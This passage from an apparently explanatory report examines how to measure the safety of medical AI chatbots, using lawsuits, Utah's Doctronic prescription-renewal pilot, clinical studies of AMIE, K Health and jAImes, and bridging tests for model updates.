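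Lawsuits describe fewer cases in more detail. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two suits against OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. In July 2026, a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, alleged that the chatbot had discouraged him from getting treatment and that he had nearly died as a result. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She had died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

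These allegations may be true, but they come from complaints, which give only one side's account. To decide whether the chatbot caused the harm, a court or researcher would need the whole conversation, the medical record and some idea of what the patient would have done without the chatbot. The Florida man might have delayed treatment anyway. The Seattle woman might already have decided to stop her medication, and epilepsy can kill even people who take their medication as prescribed.

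Even if both accounts are correct, we can't tell from two lawsuits how often chatbots injure people. Suppose 50 million people ask a chatbot about their health. If one in a million is seriously harmed and one in ten of those sues, there will be five suits. There will also be five if one in 10,000 is seriously harmed and one in 1,000 of those sues, but the chatbot will have injured 5,000 people instead of 50. Publicity can also increase the number of suits without any change in the chatbot, because people who read about one case may realise that something similar happened to them.

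Lawsuits and incident reports are most useful for deciding what to look for. Based on the two suits, researchers could search the logs for conversations in which a chatbot talks someone out of seeking care or helps them reduce an essential medicine. They could then estimate how often this happens from a sample with a known denominator. A court case may also bring together the transcript and the medical record, which the jAImes researchers could not do. One well-documented case can show how an injury happened, though it can't be used to estimate the rate.

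### Withdrawing supervision in stages

Some developers plan to begin with full supervision and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It may not start new drugs, change treatment plans or renew controlled substances. But the list of about 190 permitted drugs includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and renewing one of these wrongly could be serious.

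Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. The last column of the table assumes that each patient has one renewal and that reviewers catch every error.

| Phase | Who is included | Physician's review | One-sided 95% upper bound if reviewers find no dangerous renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
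| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

Reviewing a renewal afterwards measures the AI's error rate just as well as reviewing it beforehand, but protects the patient less. The delay matters less for renewals than for advice about chest pain, because a physician who finds a mistake in a 90-day prescription the day after it was issued can usually correct it after the patient has taken one or two tablets. This makes renewals a fairly good place to try withdrawing supervision in stages, although a single dose can be dangerous for some patients.

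By the third phase, most errors would go unread. If reviewers check a random 5% of renewals, an average of 20 dangerous renewals will have occurred by the time they read their first dangerous one. At 10%, the average is ten. The error rate affects how long this takes but doesn't change these averages. Doctronic also plans to have an LLM check every interaction, much as Lange and colleagues did. The jAImes result suggests that reviewers will still need the random sample to find out what the LLM misses.

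The agreement specifies how many patients each phase includes but sets no numerical safety threshold. Its measures of the AI's readiness include the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase. A firmer rule might require 900 consecutive renewals with no serious error, which would put the rate below about one in 300. It might also restore review before prescriptions are issued if physicians later found two serious errors within 1,000 renewals. Officials can cancel the pilot at any time, but a limit set in advance is harder to dispute once a popular service is running.

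### The first results from Utah

After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

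At these percentages, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that the physician was not ready to approve. Without review, all 65 would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Many might have been harmless, since a physician who asks for a blood test has not necessarily found a danger. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. It also reports no serious safety incidents. Physicians were approving every prescription at that time, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen without physician review.

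Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure, as in Doctronic's earlier study of 500 visits. Nobody reports a second review of the approved renewals, where the first physician might have missed a drug interaction.

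The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might have missed it too. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but equal rates of disagreement can hide different kinds of error. For example, two physicians may disagree about whether an eight-month-old blood test is recent enough, while a physician may disagree with the AI because it overlooked failing kidneys.

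Utah has since arranged an independent check of the data and removed one drug from the list. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, will also have outside evaluators. Outside evaluation is clearly better than relying on a company's own physicians for the evidence.

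Doctronic was still in Phase One in August, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Fierce Healthcare also says physicians check 10% of cases in Phase Two, but the agreement requires them to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same account as the agreement. A 10% check would cover about 100 decisions. If it found no dangerous renewals, the upper bound on their rate would be 3%, compared with 0.3% if physicians reviewed every decision and found none.

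Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals too cautious. That would be more convenient, but the system might approve some renewals that it now rightly refers. The physicians' earlier reviews would not show how safe the changed system was, so the count of 250 patients should start again.

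### The argument over how much review is enough

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. State officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for Phase One, but critics mostly worry about later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become intermittent.

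Utah officials have since proposed a strict definition of review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under a draft law that the state published on 24 November, "meaningful review" requires a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with the authority to change or reject it. Review does not count if it covers only a sample of outputs, happens afterwards, or is done by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time.

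By this definition, patients in Doctronic's second and third phases would have no meaningful review. The draft would still let such systems operate under a temporary agreement with the state, but patients could sue whoever controls the system for malpractice. This distinction seems sensible. Reading a sample of renewals is a good way to estimate how often the AI is wrong, which a state needs to know before it allows wider use, but it doesn't protect patients whose renewals nobody reads.

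In Utah's pilot, Doctronic knows who its patients are, unlike the operator of jAImes. With permission, researchers could therefore follow these patients through pharmacy and hospital records and compare them with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal may go to a hospital where no one knows about the pilot, so waiting to hear of harm is a weak method when researchers could look for it in the records.

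### What the law requires after release

In the European Union, monitoring duties depend on a product's category. Lange and colleagues explain that Article 72 of the AI Act requires active, systematic monitoring of high-risk AI systems throughout their working life. The Medical Device Regulation separately requires surveillance of medical devices after release. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease in individual patients.

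An outside legal assessment concluded that jAImes was neither a high-risk system nor a medical device, because it is meant only to provide general information. The main requirement for jAImes under the AI Act, in effect since 2 August 2026, is that users be told they are talking to an AI. The operator reviewed the conversations voluntarily. If the operator adds personal advice or symptom tracking, it will have to reconsider whether jAImes is a medical device. Users can receive a dangerous answer about a drug whether or not a chatbot is classed as a medical device, and they may not know or care how it is classed.

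In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. The FDA says that AI tools need oversight throughout their life. But the device rules often do not cover a chatbot that provides only general health information, and the agency does not always step in when an AI does more. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

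Doctronic's main monitoring duties for renewals therefore come from its agreement with Utah. Each month it must report to the state how many renewals it accepted and denied and how often it agreed with physicians, and include a random selection of redacted cases. It must also report complaints and known injuries, and deliver a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. The agreement covers only the renewal service, so it excludes people who ask Doctronic's free chatbot about a new symptom, although their questions may be riskier than a request to renew a blood-pressure prescription.

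## Applying a result to other patients and newer models

Suppose researchers find dangerous advice in 1% of a chatbot's conversations at one clinic. A second clinic that wants to use the chatbot may have older patients, work in another language or receive a newer version of the software, and any of these could change the rate. Before relying on the 1% figure, the second clinic needs to know which patients the researchers studied, which ones they left out, and which version of the chatbot they tested.

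### How two studies arrived at their patients

In both the prospective study of AMIE and the retrospective study at Cedars-Sinai, the researchers analysed far fewer visits than they started with.

| Stage | AMIE in Boston | K Health at Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,452 scheduled urgent care visits | 1,023 visits by adults with acute symptoms |
| First cut | 140 patients agreed by telephone | 733 visits had one of the chosen kinds of symptom |
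| Second cut | 114 began a chat | 639 had complete records |
| Third cut | 100 finished it | 506 had advice from the AI |
| Analysed | 98 (6.7%) | 461 (45.1%) |

Brodeur and colleagues write that approximately 10% of urgent care visits were enrolled in the study. This fits the 140 patients who agreed by telephone, but the safety results come from the patients who finished a chat, about 7% of visits. Of the 40 who agreed but did not finish, 20 never completed the consent form, six did not turn up, 12 had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and two wanted help with an excluded complaint.

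The entry rules were strict. Patients had to belong to the practice already, have a single complaint, have English recorded as their main language and use the clinic's online portal. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who had only a phone. The hospital's ethics rules excluded patients known to be pregnant. The researchers excluded mental health complaints because they had not tested AMIE on them even in simulations, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50 partway through.

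The patients who took part resembled the clinic's other urgent care patients in sex and ethnicity, but not in age or illness. Patients over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, while only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older. Rare and complex conditions made up 20.5% of diagnoses at the clinic and 8% in the study. Metabolic and hormonal disorders made up 6.4% at the clinic and 0% in the study. Chance alone would produce either of these gaps less than 1% of the time. An LLM sorted the diagnoses into categories, so the diagnosis percentages are approximate.

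Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their patients were younger, but consider them similar enough in other ways to suggest that the findings generalise. The patients also had different illnesses, which is a good reason to doubt this, because a chatbot is probably more likely to misjudge a rare or complicated disease than back pain.

Retrospective samples are also selective, even though nobody at Cedars-Sinai had to consent. Zeltzer and colleagues dropped 290 visits because they had decided beforehand to study only the kinds of symptoms on which the software had already proved accurate. They dropped another 94 because of incomplete records, mostly missing answers to the software's questions (42 visits) or video recordings (36). They also dropped 133 visits in which the software had withheld its advice, as it does when it estimates a middling probability that the patient needs an emergency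 department. It then suggests only that the physician consider sending the patient there. Finally, they dropped 45 visits that a clinician other than a physician had handled.

The 133 visits probably matter most for safety, because the software could not determine whether these patients needed urgent help. Excluding them makes sense for a clinic whose software also gives no advice in such cases, but would be misleading for one whose chatbot answers everybody. If such a chatbot gave potentially harmful advice in 10% of the 133 visits and, like the K Health software, in 2.8% of the other 461, the overall rate would be 4.4%, or about 26 of 594 visits.

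Both teams therefore excluded many of the cases in which harm is most likely. This was understandable, because nobody should test a new chatbot first on people who may be having a heart attack. But it means that AMIE's record of no safety stops and the K Health software's low rate of potential harm both come from patients with fairly manageable problems. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their study went on to emergency care, so they could not study how AMIE handles that situation with real patients.

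### Selection that is harder to see

Hayat and colleagues took 500 consecutive visits for the Doctronic study, which makes it look less selective. But they excluded visits with incomplete transcripts, which may have removed patients who gave up because the chat was going badly or because they felt too ill to type. All the visits also came from one week in early March, when sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis were the most common diagnoses, so the same clinic might have had quite different results in August.

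In SymptomAI, a trial of five chatbot versions, Google Research enrolled 40,000 Fitbit users. Of these, 13,917 completed a conversation and 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Physicians reviewed 517 of the cases, so the most careful assessment of accuracy covers 1.3% of enrolled users.

Of the 13,917 people in the study, 1,228 reported a diagnosis, and this drop is a particular problem for judging safety. If the chatbot tells a man with an early heart problem that he has indigestion, he may decide not to see a doctor. He would then have no diagnosis to report, so the researchers couldn't count the mistake. Google Research found that people who reported a diagnosis were similar in age, gender and type of illness to the whole group. This offers limited reassurance because the researchers used the chatbot's own diagnoses as labels for the whole group, so their data would list the man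 as having indigestion.

A study that includes every conversation still covers only the people who chose to use the chatbot. Lange and colleagues analysed everything people asked jAImes during the 129 days, but people who find a German foundation's website and type questions into it are not typical of everyone with Parkinson's disease. Users gave their age group in only 11% of conversations, most often 60 to 69, so it is hard to tell who was missing.

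### Reweighting to another clinic

When researchers know how the rate of harm differs between groups, they can adjust it to a new population. For two groups, the calculation is:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups, w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the new clinic's patients, and R is the expected rate of harm there.

Suppose harm occurs in 0.5% of conversations with younger patients and 3% of those with older patients. If 20% of the patients in the study are older, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3%, or 1.0%. If 55% of the patients at another clinic are older, the rate there is 0.45 × 0.5% + 0.55 × 3%, or about 1.9%. The overall rate nearly doubles, although the risk within each age group is the same.

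The mix of complaints can matter as much as age. At Cedars-Sinai, adjudicators scored the AI's advice above the physician's decisions in 20.8% of all visits but in 40.8% of visits for urinary symptoms, which implies about 16% for the other complaints. At a clinic where half the visits were for urinary symptoms, the AI would score higher in about 28% of visits. A company could therefore improve its headline result by choosing where to run the study, without changing its software.

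Reweighting makes a small study less precise. If 20 of a study's 100 patients are older, compared with 55% at the new clinic, each older patient has to count as 2.75 people and each younger one as 0.56. By the usual approximation, the 100 conversations then give an estimate only as precise as 57 conversations with patients in the new clinic's age mix would. If none of the 20 older patients came to harm, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harm among older patients is about 14%, which is too high to be of much use.

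The method also assumes that the older patients in the study resemble those at the new clinic, which seems doubtful in Boston. The supervisors noticed that older patients often needed long chats because they typed slowly, took many medicines and had complicated histories. But those who took part all owned a computer and were willing to share its screen with a stranger. Giving them extra weight would make the sample older, but only by counting the older patients most confident with computers several times.

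Weighting a study's results can't supply a rate of harm for a group that nobody studied. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients resemble those in the study and have a 1% rate of harm, while the other 10% are pregnant and their rate is unknown. The clinic's overall rate is 1% if the pregnant patients' rate is also 1%, but 1.9% if theirs is 10%. The study's data don't favor either figure, so the clinic should not assume that the study's rate applies to pregnant patients. Until it knows more, it can keep the chatbot away from them or have a clinician supervise their conversations.

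How soon patients see a doctor after the chat also matters. The patients in Boston saw one within five days. At a clinic with a three-week wait, the same false reassurance could do much more harm, even if the patients and the chatbot were identical. A clinic that adopts a chatbot from a study should therefore check how soon its own patients would see someone who could correct a mistake.

### Evidence from other languages and places

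Changing the language can change the kinds of mistakes a chatbot makes as well as their number. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* compared answers in English and Traditional Chinese. The English answers tended to describe services that did not fit the local health system, while the Chinese ones recommended unproven additional therapies. Recommending unproven therapies seems more dangerous, since a patient can act on the recommendation immediately. A reviewer using a checklist based on the English answers might have missed this problem. The researchers conclude that testing in one language is inadequate for a multilingual health system. This also applies in Boston, where the study excluded patients whose main language was not English.

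Google Research made one of the few direct attempts to check whether a result carries over to another population, testing SymptomAI on 1,509 people from a general survey panel. Their illnesses differed considerably from those of the Fitbit users. The correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions for 72.6% of the panel, compared with 77.7% of the Fitbit users. Google Research considers the two rates similar and takes this as a sign that the results generalise.

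That is reasonable for a first check of accuracy, but less reassuring about safety. The share of people whose diagnosis the chatbot missed rose from 22.3% to 27.4%, an increase of nearly a quarter. With more than 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. An LLM marked the answers in both groups, and the study does not show whether the extra misses were dangerous.

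Studies at several sites provide less evidence about harm. The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o covered 16 clinics, but they belonged to one company and the LLM advised clinicians. The researchers who tested PreA at two Chinese hospitals did not compare harm. Schaekermann and Chen describe the planned American trial with Included Health as a way to study more patients across a range of places and conditions, which the Boston study could not do.

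A larger trial will help most if the researchers report results by site, language and age. Suppose a trial finds no harmful events in 3,000 conversations divided equally among ten clinics. The one-sided upper bound on the rate of harmful events is 0.1% for all the clinics together but 1% for any one of them. The pooled bound applies to an average patient across the ten clinics. A clinic with an unusual population should give more weight to the 1% bound, or find out which of the ten it most resembles.

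### A new model halfway through a study

After 50 chats, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE's underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the remaining patients, because Pro had become too slow on their research servers. They expected performance to fall only slightly.

No supervisor stopped a chat with either model, but each model had only about 50 chats. The two-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of stopped chats is therefore about 7% for each model, compared with 3.6% for all 100 chats together. The lower figure is valid only if the two models were equally safe. This is plausible, since they came from the same family and the supervisors applied the same rules throughout, but 50 chats each are too few to check it. Even if one model missed the correct diagnosis in 10% of cases and the other in 20%, a comparison of two groups of 50 would detect the difference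 less than a third of the time.

The comparison would also have been unfair because the researchers raised the payment to patients at around the same time. If the larger payment attracted people who were less interested in technology, the two groups would differ in more than the model they used. Researchers who expect to change models can avoid this by randomly assigning patients to the old and new versions for a few weeks.

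A researcher who thinks the old evidence is only partly relevant can give it less weight. If each chat with the first model counts as half a chat with the second, the second model has the equivalent of 75 chats and an upper bound of about 4.8%. This is more sensible than ignoring the first 50 chats or counting them in full. But the weight of one half is a judgment, so someone other than the developer should choose it before seeing the results.

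Lange and colleagues handled changes more carefully. The operator of jAImes revised the chatbot's instructions after its first day in public, and the researchers excluded that day's conversations. The operator then kept the instructions, models and documents fixed until the study period ended, so it is clear which system the results describe. But freezing a system may leave patients using a faulty version for longer, so researchers should do it only if they will fix any serious danger at once and record when they did so.

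At the first maintenance after Lange and colleagues evaluated the system, the operator replaced both the software that matches questions to documents and the model that drafted answers from them. The suppliers have also retired some of the models, so nobody can reproduce every old answer exactly. When the study appeared in September 2026, users had been talking to a different version for nearly six months.

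Some of the evidence should still apply when a chatbot moves to a newer model. Older patients will still type slowly, and patients will still forget to mention a medicine. But how often the chatbot makes a dangerous mistake depends on the model, its instructions and the documents it uses, and changing any of these can remove old errors or introduce new ones.

### What stored conversations can show

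Running a full patient study after every update would be impractical, because developers change their products faster than researchers can recruit patients. Researchers can instead run a bridging test, a smaller study that checks whether the evidence on an old version applies to a new one. The cheapest kind uses stored conversations. Researchers give the new version a real conversation up to and including one of the patient's messages, and record its reply. Adjudicators then compare this reply with the one the patient received, without knowing which version wrote which.

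Suppose adjudicators rate the old version's replies as dangerous in 20 of 1,000 conversations. The new version corrects 15 of these but gives a dangerous reply in five conversations that the old one had handled safely. The total falls from 20 to 10, a difference that is just statistically significant (P = 0.04). But if all five new errors concern blood thinners, for example, the developer should probably delay the update for questions about medicines, even though the new version is safer on average.

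Researchers need to generate more than one reply per conversation, because an LLM can answer the same message differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a message one time in ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of showing the problem, and 20 attempts have about an 88% chance of showing it at least once. To save effort, researchers could make repeated attempts only for messages about emergencies, essential medicines and suicide.

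A test should include known failures, but passing them proves little. When the revised jAImes passed a retest of the suicidal conversation it had mishandled, Lange and colleagues wrote that this "verifies remediation of the specific failure only". A developer can easily fix the chatbot's response to the exact message that caused trouble but not to a slightly different one, so the test should also include conversations the developer has never seen.

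### Why a transcript cannot answer a new question

Stored conversations work well for a service such as jAImes, where many users sent only one message. They work much less well for a system that takes a medical history, because each of the patient's messages answers a particular question the system asked.

Suppose the old version asked a woman with a headache where the pain was, and she said it was at the back of her head. The new version asks whether the pain came on suddenly. This is a better question, because sudden onset can be a sign of a brain haemorrhage, but the transcript contains no answer to it. If the researchers continue with her recorded reply, she seems to ignore the question. If they stop, they learn only that the new version asked a sensible question.

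The two versions soon ask different questions. If the new version asks essentially the same question as the old one 90% of the time, the chance that ten stored answers in a row still fit its questions is about 35%, and at 70% the chance is less than 3%.

Replaying a transcript can also make the new version look better than it is. If the old version asked about medicines and the patient mentioned a blood thinner, the new version receives this fact even if it would never have asked. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this advantage is substantial. It turned 1,000 published cases into simulated visits. Each model received one sentence about the patient and had to ask for the history, examination findings and test results, with a limit of 50 requests. The simulated patient answered only what the model asked. Every model diagnosed the cases less accurately when it had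 to ask for information than when it received the whole case at the start, and the models that asked better questions lost less accuracy.

These were difficult cases from a medical journal, and many real patients volunteer more than the simulated ones did. But the trial of SymptomAI supports the same conclusion with real users. All five versions ran on the same model, and the four that interviewed people before suggesting a diagnosis were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Each version drew out different information, so a transcript from one is a poor guide to what patients would have told another. Google Research notes a related problem in its comparison with physicians, who worked from stored chats and could not ask their own questions.

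*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on 2,437 question-and-answer threads from an online medical forum, including the patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5's performance fell by 11% between the first and third turns, and Claude Haiku's by 27.5%. The threads come from people who wanted help, which is an advantage over invented cases. But the patients wrote their follow-up questions after reading a physician's reply, and might have asked something else after reading the model's. Part of the drop may therefore come from follow-up questions that don't fit the model's earlier answers.

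Simulated patients can answer new questions, so they fill some of this gap. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes how Google tests its newer version of AMIE on both single replies and complete simulated conversations. It uses both because a good system may ask about the location of abdominal pain early in one conversation and late in another, and a test of one fixed turn can't show whether it would have asked eventually. However, simulated patients in the Oxford experiment got better results from the models than real people did.

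A sensible bridging test would therefore start with stored conversations, to look for dangerous replies to real patients' messages. Researchers would then use simulated patients to check whether the new version still asks the important questions. If it passes both tests, a clinician should supervise its first real conversations, and the number supervised should depend on the rate of harm the researchers need to rule out. A new underlying model should need all three steps, though a corrected document about one drug might need only the first.

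### The models studied and the models in use

By December 2026, several newer generations of LLMs had come into use, so most of the evidence on real patients concerns old software.

| System | What the researchers studied | When patients used it |
|---|---|---|
| K Health at Cedars-Sinai | Mostly older machine learning, not an LLM | June and July 2024 |
| Doctronic | More than 100 LLM-based agents working together | March 2025 |
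| AMIE in Boston | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | April to November 2025 |
| SymptomAI | Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| jAImes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2 | November 2025 to March 2026 |

Published error rates probably overstate how often newer models make many kinds of factual mistake, since these models have more knowledge and reason better. A clinic could test this with little effort by asking its current system the questions about medicines that jAImes answered wrongly. But an average improvement is weak evidence that rare, dangerous errors have become less common, and patients may trust a better model more and check its advice less. In November 2026, Ravenda and colleagues reported that models still lost accuracy when they had to gather the facts themselves.

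Newer systems also do things that older ones could not. The Boston patients used AMIE through text chat. Google has since built a version that holds a video consultation, interprets what it sees and hears, and guides the patient through a physical examination. In simulated consultations, patient actors preferred it to text chat, and physicians rated it favourably. But if a patient presses the wrong part of the abdomen or the camera misses a faint rash, the system may reassure someone who needs urgent care. The Boston study provides no evidence about such errors because AMIE didn't examine anyone there.
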